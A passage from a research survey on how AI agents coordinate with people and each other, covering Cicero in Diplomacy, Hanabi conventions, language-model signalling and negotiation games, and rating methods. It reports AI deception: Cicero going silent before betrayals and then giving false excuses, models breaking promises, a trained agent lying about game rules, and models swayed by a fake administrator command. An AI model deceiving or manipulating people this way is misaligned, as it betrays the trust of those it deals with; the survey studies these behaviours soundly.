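By the end of a game, players identified Cicero with an average F-score of 0.81. The F-score combines the share of bots they found with the share of their bot guesses that were right. But about four of every six opponents were copies of Cicero, so if bots are the class being detected, a player who called everyone a bot would also have scored about 0.8. Better evidence that players could recognize Cicero is that those who had met it before were better at identifying it than first-time players.

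Cicero could also mislead people without stating a false plan. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero often went silent before betraying a player. It generated only messages that were honest about its plan, and the filter rejected all of them because they would have revealed the attack. When Cicero still planned to work with the player afterwards, it often opened the next round by apologising for not seeing the player's message in time. People frequently accepted this excuse and kept cooperating. A count of broken commitments would miss this tactic because Cicero hadn't promised anything.

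Zijlstra added that the excuse worked as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly with the same player. Anonymity helps here, because people who cannot recognise Cicero in their next game cannot connect it with its earlier silences or its usual openings. One of the experts who judged Diplodocus-Low thought that its reasons for changing alliances were predictable enough to exploit, but in the anonymous games nobody could use such knowledge from one game to the next. Bakhtin and colleagues hid their agents' identities partly so that players could not agree to eliminate the computer first.

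Cicero considered how its messages would affect the current turn, but not their effect on relationships over the rest of the game. The researchers expect formats with longer negotiation to be harder, because players there discuss more detailed plans. They also suspect that time pressure made people more likely to overlook Cicero's mistakes. The 2024 games doubled the negotiation time to ten minutes, which is still short. No experiment here tested either agent in a league where the same people repeatedly play a known agent with slow negotiation.

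### Human partners in Hanabi

In Hanabi, no player gains by deceiving a partner, so a failure to cooperate is more direct evidence of mismatched conventions. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot. The order varied, and players weren't told which agent was which. SmartBot follows hand-written rules and, according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), uses common human conventions. Siu and colleagues had expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular, because its training prepares it for unfamiliar partners.

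Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand, and thought it was the better player. Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Three people reached 24 out of 25 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had scored a total of 70 points with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

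The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest difference in score. Its sample also leaned towards experienced players, and it compared only two agents. But a later experiment supports its main finding. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* tested agents with 241 people and found that the team's score predicted their preferences less well than other measures, such as how varied an agent's actions were. Optimising an agent only for score may therefore produce a partner that people would rather not play with.

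Anchoring agents to human games has also worked well in Hanabi. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired human players with two agents unfamiliar to them, a piKL agent and a best response to an imitation policy, and compared the scores with those of human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. Both agents outscored the experts overall. When the partners were also experts, however, the human experts clearly outscored the agents. The groups were small and the margins of error large, but the pattern suggests that the agents learned the conventions experts share less well than they learned how most players play.

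### Imitation players as a test

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat, so researchers often use imitations of people as test partners. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, set up a standard test of this kind for Hanabi. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, where players follow a published collection of conventions. They trained networks to imitate these players, then improved the networks by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original imitation.

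This penalty uses the same divergence as piKL but with the two policies swapped, D(τ ‖ π) instead of D(π ‖ τ). As a result, the penalty is largest when the agent fails to make moves that people often make, whereas in piKL it is largest when the agent makes moves that people rarely make.

The researchers keep the four resulting players on their own server so that nobody can train an agent against them. Anyone who registers an experiment in advance can play 1,000 games with them. To encourage methods that need little human data, the researchers released only 3,079 of the human games. In an optional second test, an agent predicts people's moves in games it has not seen. The researchers also tested existing methods on the challenge, including off-belief learning, fictitious co-play and an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that producing partners that suit people is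 still very difficult with current methods.

A high score in this challenge is evidence of playing well with people only to the extent that the imitation players reproduce human conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues planned several checks, such as whether the improved players still work well with the original imitations and predict human moves. These checks average over many moves, so they could miss a convention that people rarely use.

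### Locating conventions in play

A low cross-play score shows that two players follow different conventions, but not which ones. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, locate them move by move. Whenever someone plays a card in Hanabi, they calculate the probability that the play will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They define the convention gap as

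average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

In Hanabi, playing a card known only to be red may look reckless. If such plays nearly always succeed, the hint probably meant more than "this card is red". This gap between apparent risk and actual success is an imperfect measure, because it can also arise when a partner tends to hint cards that are safe to play.

Fukushima and Puphal applied this to 425 human games from hanab.live and to five levels of off-belief learning. The gap was 1.6 percentage points for first-level agents, which read hints literally, 21.7 for fifth-level agents and 26.2 for people. But people scored lower on average than the fifth-level agents, 18.5 points against 24.2. A large gap therefore shows heavy use of conventions, but not necessarily better play.

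Most of the agents' gap came from one convention, playing a card as soon as the partner hints its colour. The fifth-level agents made 40% of their plays this way. If the hints had carried only their literal meaning, 41% of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did. People used the convention about as successfully, though less often.

People and agents differed most in their use of hints like the "finesse", in which a player hints about one card to get their partner to play a different card that no hint has touched. In 193 such plays after colour hints, the literal failure rate was 69.6% and the actual rate was 5.7%. The fifth-level agents almost never made this play. Off-belief learning interprets a hint as if it came from a fixed earlier policy, and Fukushima and Puphal suggest that such a method may be unable to express this kind of hint.

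Human players can use the finesse with strangers because both partners have already learned the convention from their community. Among pairs with only one recorded game together and few other recorded games, the gap was still 22.1 points. The results describe this community, and people who learned Hanabi at home may play quite differently.

The researchers also blocked conventions in the fifth-level agents to measure how much each added to the score. Blocking the eight largest one at a time produced drops that summed to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. Agents that could not use one convention conveyed some of the same information through another, for example by playing the card a turn later. A convention's gap is therefore a poor guide to how many points a team would lose without it.

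### What imitation preserves

Fukushima and Puphal then trained an imitation network on 1,700 of the human games that Dizdarević and colleagues had released. The network learned the common convention of playing a newly hinted card and used it about as successfully as the fifth-level agents, but it did not reproduce the success of the rarer human plays. After a colour hint to another card, the gap was 61.3 points for people and −5.7 for the network. The network also learned that people sometimes play the newest card in their hand without any hint about it, but not when they do so, and its own plays of this kind failed 95.5% of the time.

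A network trained to imitate fifth-level agents on a similar number of games kept most of their conventions, so a shortage of data does not affect all conventions equally. The human-specific plays are rare, with each kind of play with an unhinted card making up about 1% of the plays in the released games.

However, the choice of partner weakens the test. The imitation of people scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so the researchers paired it with a fifth-level agent. Those agents hardly ever use the finesse, so even a perfect imitation of a human player would misread some of their hints as finesses. The imitation of fifth-level agents did not have this problem, because its partner followed the conventions it had learned. The result therefore shows that the human imitation failed with this partner, but not how much of the finesse it had learned.

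The players in the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge learned from far more games and then improved by self-play, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test them. In their experiments with agents, imitation became more faithful as the number of games grew from 1,858 to 20,000, so these players may well preserve rare conventions. Until someone checks, doing well with them shows that an agent can handle common human conventions, but the agent may still fail when an expert partner tries a finesse.

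## Language models as partners and negotiators

An imitation network trained on a couple of thousand Hanabi games misses the rarer human conventions. Large language models have learned from far more human data, much of it text about how people plan, bargain and cooperate. If this has taught every model to treat the same choices as obvious, models from different developers could reach the same equilibrium without the developers agreeing on one. They might still fail to coordinate with people, since the models could agree on choices that people would not make.

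### Choosing the obvious answer

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on focal points, using questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players either picked any answer, guessed what a partner would choose, or tried to match a partner. The score is the chance that two players agree, multiplied by the number of options, so players who choose at random score about 1.

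When players only had to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did. Nobody was trying to coordinate in that condition, so this mostly means that models give less varied answers. When players had to match each other's answers, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, the models tended to choose whatever was central, while people used a wider range of cues, some of them cultural.

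More reasoning did not help. The logs of one model, GPT-oss-120B, contain long arguments that end with choosing the first option in the list, although the researchers had shuffled the lists. Telling models to choose the option most salient to people had little effect. Telling them to choose the most culturally relevant option raised their agreement to the human level or above, so the models had some relevant knowledge but did not use it without being told to.

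Aharon and colleagues also tried a mixed-motive game in which two players each decide who should get each disk on a board. If they agree, the recipient gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The researchers paired the models' choices with those students had made in an earlier experiment. GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 points and the students 32.0, about the same as under a simple rule that gives each disk to the nearer player. A smaller version of the model also averaged 28.5, but the students paired with it averaged only 18.8.

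### A light that means cat or dog

Hayler and colleagues tested language models on nine small games, each built around one difficulty, such as finding a safe fallback or deciding who goes first. They based one game on a video of two Waymo cars stuck at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. They told the models that their partners would be independently developed agents and that the goal was to do well with them.

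The models played as text agents or code agents. A text agent read the rules, its role and what had happened so far, and replied with a move. It played with a second instance of the same model or, in a few of the games, with a different model. A code agent read the rules and wrote a program for both players. The researchers tested each program with itself, with another program by the same model, and with programs by other models.

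In Cat & Dog, Alice can let Bob see the pet, which earns the pair a safe 5, or she can signal to him with a free light whose meaning they have never agreed on. The code agents averaged the following scores.

| Model | Program with itself | Two programs by this model | With other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
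| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| Average | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

If each program gave the light a meaning at random, strangers would average 0. Programs from different models averaged −0.5, with a standard error of about 1, which is no better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were each consistent from one program to the next, but this didn't help with partners that gave the light the opposite meaning. Claude Opus 4.5's programs mostly contradicted each other. The figures in the middle column are based on only three pairs of programs per model.

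Many programs derived the light's meaning from an ordering. Some matched the cat with "on" because they took each to be first in its pair. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they matched the cat with "off". Alphabetical order is no more reliable, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Katze* comes after *Hund* in German.

Text agents had the same trouble. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning was better than the other. It still turned the light on to mean cat, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took the light for an active warning and guessed dog. It called this the "natural convention" and never considered bailing out. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which pet they saw, so even a partner who knew their habits would have learned nothing from it.

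### Wording, size and effort

Some language models play differently after changes that leave the payoffs alone and so should not affect a player who reasons from them. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the barrier more often, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to bail out.

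In the original English version, those two smaller models had found the safe policy that the larger ones missed. They removed the barrier as Alice, and as Bob they bailed out if they saw only a signal. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, did much worse than Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion.

Extra reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort, because it more often concluded that a shared convention existed. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 never removed the barrier at low effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort. Grok 4.5's share rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 11% at high effort, whereas the older GPT-5.2 had removed the barrier about 75% of the time. These percentages describe only Alice's choice, and a model that signals could still do well with a partner that reads the signal the same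 way.

A model is most likely to find such a partner in a copy of itself, so the researchers told text agents that the other player was an identical instance of the same model. A model with a stable view of what the light naturally means could then safely rely on that view and earn 10. The results got worse. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both pets. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, which had removed the barrier more than 95% of the time when they saw a dog, now did so about half the time. The models became more willing to rely on a convention when told about the copy, but they still lacked a stable one.

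### When labels help

Labels sometimes let players coordinate when payoffs alone could not. In one of the nine games, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and chooses A, B or C. B is a safe choice that earns 8. Using A for one card and C for the other can earn 10, but only if the second player knows which letter goes with which card. Programs written by different models averaged 9.5, because most of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. A method that ignores the labels, such as Other-Play, would earn only 8.

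The same habit caused failures in a version of the game where only the reverse matching, A with 2 and C with 1, can earn 10 every time. Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed the order of the labels, and pairings of different models averaged 6.5. In another game, one lever paid slightly more than the rest, while a big red arrow marked a different lever. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the marked lever in all six runs, and Gemini 3 Pro chose the better-paying one. Both choices are sensible, but agents also need to agree on which kind of cue takes priority.

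The best evidence for shared human conventions comes from the game of hints and guesses where off-belief learning does poorly. One player sees which of the partner's cards is the target and must point to it by showing a card from their own hand. Sometimes the right hint is a card that resembles the target. When no card does, the hint works because the partner can rule out the cards that a different hint would have fitted better. Four recent models, playing as text agents, chose the same hint as people would 100% of the time in three of the four scenarios and 94% of the time in the hardest. Code agents did badly because they fell back on sorting cards or counting positions.

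So text supplies some conventions that models can use with strangers. But it also supplies several incompatible ways to read an on-off light, and the models did not reliably distinguish cases with a shared convention from cases with conflicting ones.

### Agreeing on principles in words

Hayler and colleagues propose that every developer add the same short statement of principles, called a coordination-friendly definition, to the prompt. This is a counterpart to the shared learning rules of zero-shot coordination. Their handwritten version rules out any action that depends on a signalling convention with an equivalent alternative, or on a division of roles that could just as well be reversed.

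With this statement of principles, code agents written by different models averaged 4.5 in Cat & Dog instead of −0.5. In a later test with four text agents, pairs of different models averaged about 2.9 without help. Examples of good coordination from three other games raised the average to about 4.8, but one pairing still averaged −1. With the statement, every pairing earned exactly 5 in every game. The test included only five games per pairing, so it is weak evidence about the value of examples, but the statement clearly helped.

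The principles can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game related to Cat & Dog, partners can find out what a signal means in the first round or two and use it from then on. Two instances of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 without the principles. With them, they took the safe option in every round and so averaged 50.0. In the game where the labels had been so useful, adding the principles lowered the average score between different models' programs from 9.5 to 7.1.

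In another game, two players must cross a fragile bridge one at a time. With the statement, Grok's rate of failed games rose from 14% to 30%, yet its average score improved from about −150 to −16. The pairs wasted more turns waiting for each other but avoided the 1,000-point penalty for collapsing the bridge.

The researchers also had a model propose and revise statements automatically, and kept those that did best in Cat & Dog and the bridge game. The winning statement is about a third as long as the handwritten one and recommends actions that remain "reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". It brought modest gains when different models played together, including in games not used in the search.

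Either statement is an agreement between developers, so it does not support the idea that human text settles equilibrium selection by itself. But the text does let models apply a few sentences of plain English to a new game. Designers of Other-Play agents need a list of the game's symmetries, whereas text agents have to recognise an arbitrary choice from a description. They don't always manage this. In a small version of Hanabi, neither statement improved their scores.

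### Mixed teams in Hanabi

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, found no such collapse between different models. They tested 17 models in full-size Hanabi, in teams of two to five that were usually copies of one model. The best reasoning models averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25 when the software listed what each player could deduce from past hints. Experienced human players score about 18 to 23.

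The mixed teams played in a harder setup in which each model had to keep its own notes from turn to turn. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored between the two. Adding Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points even when it took only a fifth of the turns. The SAD agents, by contrast, had lost most of their points when they played with unfamiliar partners.

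Part of this contrast arises because "self-play" means something different in each case. Two SAD agents from the same run have adapted to each other over millions of games, whereas two copies of o4-mini have never practised together. The o4-mini self-play score therefore already includes the effect of misunderstandings between strangers, and it has less room to fall when a different model joins. Some of the Oxford results show the same thing. Two text instances of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 in Cat & Dog, no better than strangers who gave the light a meaning at random. But Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for the cat as a text agent, so it coordinated with itself and did poorly with other models.

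Unlike a signal in Cat & Dog, which is worthless without a convention, a hint in Hanabi always carries its literal meaning. First-level off-belief learners score about 21 using little more than that meaning, so a team that scores 11 or 15 probably loses most of its points through poor deduction and planning. When Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on ratings of individual moves, its average score with copies of itself rose by 7.5 points, to within about 3 points of o4-mini.

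The result is hard to interpret because the researchers mixed only one pair of models, and one was clearly stronger. A stronger player can raise a team's score through better play even when some of its hints are misunderstood, so a mixed team could score between the two models' levels despite a fair number of misunderstandings. It would be better to test two models that do equally well with their own copies, because a lower score in the mixed team would then suggest a mismatch between them. Also, in teams of four or five, most of the players were copies of o4-mini. Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

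Results also depend on the scoring rule. In these games, a team that lost all three lives kept its points, whereas research on zero-shot coordination usually scores such a game as zero. Hayler and colleagues applied the stricter rule in their small Hanabi, where the first wrong play ends the game. Their text agents scored well below the 7.7 points out of 9 that specially trained agents reach. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions. The player receiving a hint often assumed every hinted card was meant to be played, when the player giving it had no such rule in mind.

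The two studies are therefore compatible. Misunderstandings between models also occur in Hanabi, but each one lowers the score only slightly in the full-size game with lenient scoring. Testing many equally strong pairs under the stricter rule would show how much misunderstandings lower the score.

### Self-play in a negotiation game

An earlier experiment is more encouraging about self-play, including in games with people. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player knows only their own values for the items. They exchange messages, then each submits a private claim. If the claims are incompatible, both get nothing.

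Suppose a deal gives one player items worth X and the other items worth Y. Liao and colleagues set the first player's reward to

X + λY,

and the second player's to the mirror image. With λ = 0, each player cares only about his or her own items, which makes the game mixed-motive. With λ = 1, both want the highest total, and with λ = −1 the game is zero-sum.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself, then trained it to imitate the dialogues that earned above-average rewards. They repeated this with each newly trained model for up to ten rounds. Crowd workers, who earned money for each point, also played with the model at various stages.

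| Objective | With itself, before | With itself, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-motive | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Untrained GPT-4 scored 4.3 and 8.8 when playing with copies of itself, and the trained model did better with its own copies. In the cooperative game, scores from play with people peaked and began to fall before the tenth round.

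Most of the improvement came from learning to reach agreement. Only 6.8% of the model's mixed-motive games with itself ended in a deal before training, compared with 96.4% afterwards. Dividing the average score by the share of games that ended in a deal gives roughly 6 points per deal both before and after, so the deals hardly improved. Liao and colleagues also found no sign that the model had learned negotiating tactics. It made fewer invalid moves and stopped inventing items. Both changes are useful with any partner, which helps explain why they carried over to games with people.

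Under strict competition, training did not improve the models' results against GPT-4, even though self-play has a theoretical guarantee in this setting. The guarantee covers methods that drive regret to zero, and imitating one's own better games is not one of them. The game also gives players little reason to make deals, because a player who claims every item gets a deal only if the other claims nothing, and so can never score below zero. The trained models' frequent failure to agree with people is therefore not necessarily bad play in this version.

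### When greed pays

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, report the opposite result in related games where models played copies of themselves rather than humans. They trained several models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each copy for its own payoff. All the models became greedy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items.

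In one of these games, two players divide ten coins each round. A private hand of rock, paper or scissors decides who values a coin at 10 and who values it at 1. Each player can send a message before claiming coins. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to the player who values them more, the pair earns 100 per round, or 50 each on average. The trained agents told the truth about their hands, but then both claimed all ten coins, so each got five and the pair earned 55, or 27.5 each on average.

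The rules for conflicting claims probably explain much of the difference from Deal or No Deal. A greedy claim in that game usually leaves both players with nothing, whereas this game divides the coins in proportion to the claims, so a player never loses by claiming more within a single round. Self-play reinforces whatever the rules reward, and the models lost the cooperative habits they had learned from text and earlier training.

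Training each agent on the sum of both payoffs produced almost perfect cooperation, with 49.9 points each. But those agents earned only 17.5 against a greedy opponent, which earned 50.6. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, in which an agent favours moves that help its partner when its own recent results have been good, and moves that hurt its partner when they have been bad. The resulting agents cooperated with cooperative partners and punished greedy ones, averaging 41.6 points with each other and 26.2 against greedy opponents. The method needs access to the partner's rewards during training, and two of the eight runs still produced greedy agents.

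Untrained models could be easy to deceive. An agent trained against a fixed copy of GPT-oss-120B, set to low reasoning effort, learned to misstate which hand beats which. GPT-oss-120B accepted claims such as scissors beating rock and gave up coins it should have kept.

### Untrained models in Diplomacy

Cicero needed a language model trained on Diplomacy messages and a separate planner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including private negotiation, from a written description of the board. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score combined years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, Kimi-K2 scored 40.6, and the weakest model scored 29.4.

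Larger models generally did better, but the prompt also had a large effect. One small model ordered its units to stay put 59% of the time. Telling it that holding was useless and that it must attack reduced this to 24%. With the aggressive prompt, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three. A low score with a plain prompt may therefore reflect a tendency to play passively by default more than an inability to plan.

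The models often broke their promises. Using another language model as judge, Duffy and colleagues estimated that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 51%. Promises to support another player's unit failed about 66% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. These figures don't separate deception from incompetence, because the judge also counted failures to act as broken promises, and models regularly issued orders that the game rejected as invalid.

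Negotiation seemed to hold o3 back. It kept better relations with the other players than Kimi-K2 did, but scored only 0.65 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When nobody could send messages, its lead grew to 3.1. The researchers suspect that friendly relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. The models were also vulnerable to crude manipulation. In a separate test, a message disguised as an administrator's command improved the sender's standing with Mistral-Small in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for lies.

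Playing only against models gives a poor idea of how human partners behave. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had people and language models compete in a conquest game with secret objectives and non-binding private deals. People preferred simpler deals and were much less reliable partners than the models. They accepted 56.3% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6% for the models. When the researchers gave the models new instructions based on these findings, the models' win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. The models had evidently not learned the most effective way to negotiate from human text alone.

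### Diplomacy without a winner

In standard Diplomacy, the players share a fixed prize, so they cannot all gain by cooperating. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the scoring so that they can. Every winter, each player receives points equal to their supply centres minus their military units, so a player with five centres and two units gets three points. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible, whatever the others collect.

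Disarming now benefits a player but leaves its centres undefended. Mukobi and colleagues prove that a simplified version with six or more players has many equilibria in which every player disarms in the same year and everyone punishes a player who breaks the arrangement. An earlier year is better for all players, and any year works except the third from the end, when a player could rearm and seize centres too late for the others to retaliate.

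If two players border the same unclaimed centre, there are also efficient equilibria that give it to one or the other. Both players want to disarm but disagree about the terms, which is the same problem as in the battle of the sexes.

The researchers tested language models from 2023, with copies of one model playing all seven countries. They measured success by the geometric mean of the players' points, which is low if even one player does badly. GPT-4 did best. It and Claude 2.0 beat players who moved at random, but many of the other models did not. Players also captured far fewer centres from one another than in the standard game.

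These peaceful arrangements were not stable. The researchers designed an exploiter that at first behaved like the GPT-4 agent. Once the others had largely disarmed, or after three years, it switched to a program trained for conquest, and near the end of the game it disarmed to collect points. Even a single exploiter profited from this strategy. The other players kept disarming next to an aggressive neighbour and still attributed peaceful motives to it after it attacked. Two exploiters in the same game gained less by the researchers' measure because they had to share the captured centres.

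The models cooperated, but they did not learn the punishment that sustains the cooperative equilibrium. Scores from play among copies of a model cannot reveal this weakness, because no copy attacks. Piche and colleagues used greedy agents to expose the same weakness in agents trained to maximise the total payoff, which did almost perfectly with one another.

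## Ranking players when interests partly align

Copies of GPT-4 did well together in Welfare Diplomacy until an exploiter joined the game. Any single score for GPT-4's skill therefore depends on how many exploiters the evaluator includes. Leaderboards still give each player one score, and different methods of computing it can rank the same players differently.

### What Elo ratings and averages assume

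Elo, the rating system best known from chess, turns the difference between two players' ratings into a predicted chance of winning. If the ratings are rᵢ and rⱼ, the formula is

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

A player rated 400 points above an opponent is predicted to win at odds of ten to one. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the result minus the prediction, so an unexpected win raises the rating more than an expected one. The ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number.

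The Elo formula assumes that skill is transitive. If one player beats a second at odds of three to one, and the second beats a third at three to one, the first must beat the third at nine to one. If results fit this pattern exactly, the same rating differences explain every match, whoever else is in the pool. Rock, paper and scissors don't fit this pattern. All three get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between rock and paper, although paper always wins.

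Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, found a cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. When results contain cycles, ratings also depend on which players are in the pool. As *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) notes, a rock player can get a high Elo rating simply because more scissors players enter the tournament.

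A common-interest game has no winner, so Elo, which rates players by wins and losses, doesn't apply. The obvious substitute is a player's average payoff. Suppose that two players who both follow convention A get 3 each, two who both follow B get 2 each, and a mismatch pays 0. The pool contains one player of each kind, and each also plays a copy of itself. A averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and B averages (0 + 2)/2 = 1. If two copies of B join the pool, A's average falls to 3/4 = 0.75, while each B's rises to (0 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.5. The ranking reverses even though no player has changed strategy. A ranks higher only if more than 40% of the pool follows A.

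An average treats every member of the pool as an equally likely partner. That is a mistake if someone has entered the same program three times to improve its rank. But if the pool is a fair sample of the partners a player will meet, B is the better convention to follow, and the average correctly ranks it higher. Scores from Diplomacy's one-versus-six tests also depend on who fills the other six seats, and the Elo table that put Diplodocus-High first describes its results among that tournament's players.

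### Melting Pot

One response is to choose the pool deliberately and keep it secret from the players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests based on this principle. Each test combines a game world, called a substrate, with a background population of agents. Developers may train their agents in the substrate as much as they like, but the agents first meet the background population during the test. The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 tests.

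There are three kinds of test. In resident mode, the agents under test outnumber the background players, so the test shows whether their way of cooperating still works with a few unfamiliar players present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adopt the majority's conventions. In universalization, copies of one agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

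Leibo and colleagues define an individual return, which is what one player earns, and a per-capita return, which is the average over a group. The main score is the per-capita return of the agents under test, excluding the background players. If the only agent under test is a single visitor, the score is that agent's individual return, but if the agents under test are a majority of residents, it also reflects how they affect each other.

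These can produce opposite rankings. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose each of eight players meets every other player once, and the background players always cooperate. The table gives the average payoff per meeting for the agents being tested.

| Agent under test | One visitor, seven background players | Seven residents, one background player |
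|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Always defects | 5 | 1.57 |

The defector ranks higher as a visitor but lower as a resident. Averaging the score over all eight players would rank the defector lower as a visitor too, since its arrival reduces that average from 3 to about 2.9. But Agapiou and colleagues point out that a total over everyone cannot serve as the general score, because it is always zero in zero-sum games. They recommend the background players' return, and how equally those players share it, as secondary measures.

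Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained to maximise their own return with "prosocial" versions trained to maximise the group's. In the stag hunt and in a version of the battle of the sexes, two of the prosocial agents did about as well as the selfish ones during training but much worse in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Prosocial agents also had lower main scores on average across the suite. But in Clean Up, where players must stop picking berries to clean a shared river, only the prosocial agents learned to do clearly better than random. Background players, whose earnings are the secondary score, usually earned more with prosocial agents.

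A secret pool prevents developers from tailoring agents to it, but someone must still choose its members and decide how much each test counts. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking depends on this weighting. The ranking also depends on which agents are entered, because each test is rescaled so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. A new agent that scores far above the rest on one test shrinks the gaps between the other agents' rescaled scores on that test, which can change their order when scores are averaged across tests.

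*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) adapted the resident and visitor tests to language-model agents. The contest's designers decided in advance which strategies counted as cooperative and scored an agent by the share of players who cooperated together. This avoids comparing one player's payoff with another's. But the contest therefore measures cooperation as its designers defined it, and a tough negotiator who gets more for itself won't necessarily rank higher.

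### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed choosing the weights by the equilibrium of a game instead of by hand. In this zero-sum game, two people each pick a player from the pool, and the first person's payoff is the logarithm of the odds that their pick beats the second person's. The equilibrium is a mix of players that no other choice beats on average. A player's rating, called the Nash average, is its average log-odds against that mix. If several mixes qualify, the method uses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread.

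Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. The equilibrium puts a third of the weight on each player, and all three are rated 0. If someone adds a copy of C, an ordinary average of the log-odds ranks B first with 1.15 and A last with −1.15, because B now usually beats two opponents and A usually loses to two. The equilibrium gives each copy of C a sixth of the weight, and all the ratings stay at 0.

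The same method can rate players on tasks, where one person chooses the player and the other chooses the hardest tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari games and found that human players tied for first with the best programs. They concluded that the commonly used games favoured skills programs already had.

Ratings of this kind can change abruptly. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, an arbitrarily small change in the win rates drops a player from a tie for first place to a rating of −1.5. They also warn that the method is only as good as its data and takes control away from the user. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks, and that a method whose ratings don't change when tasks are copied cannot give an important task more weight.

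### Payoff ratings

Nash averaging works because a two-player zero-sum game has one value and interchangeable equilibria. The game with conventions A and B has neither. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, extended the idea to any number of players and any payoffs. Their payoff rating of a strategy is its expected payoff when the player uses it, given how the others then behave:

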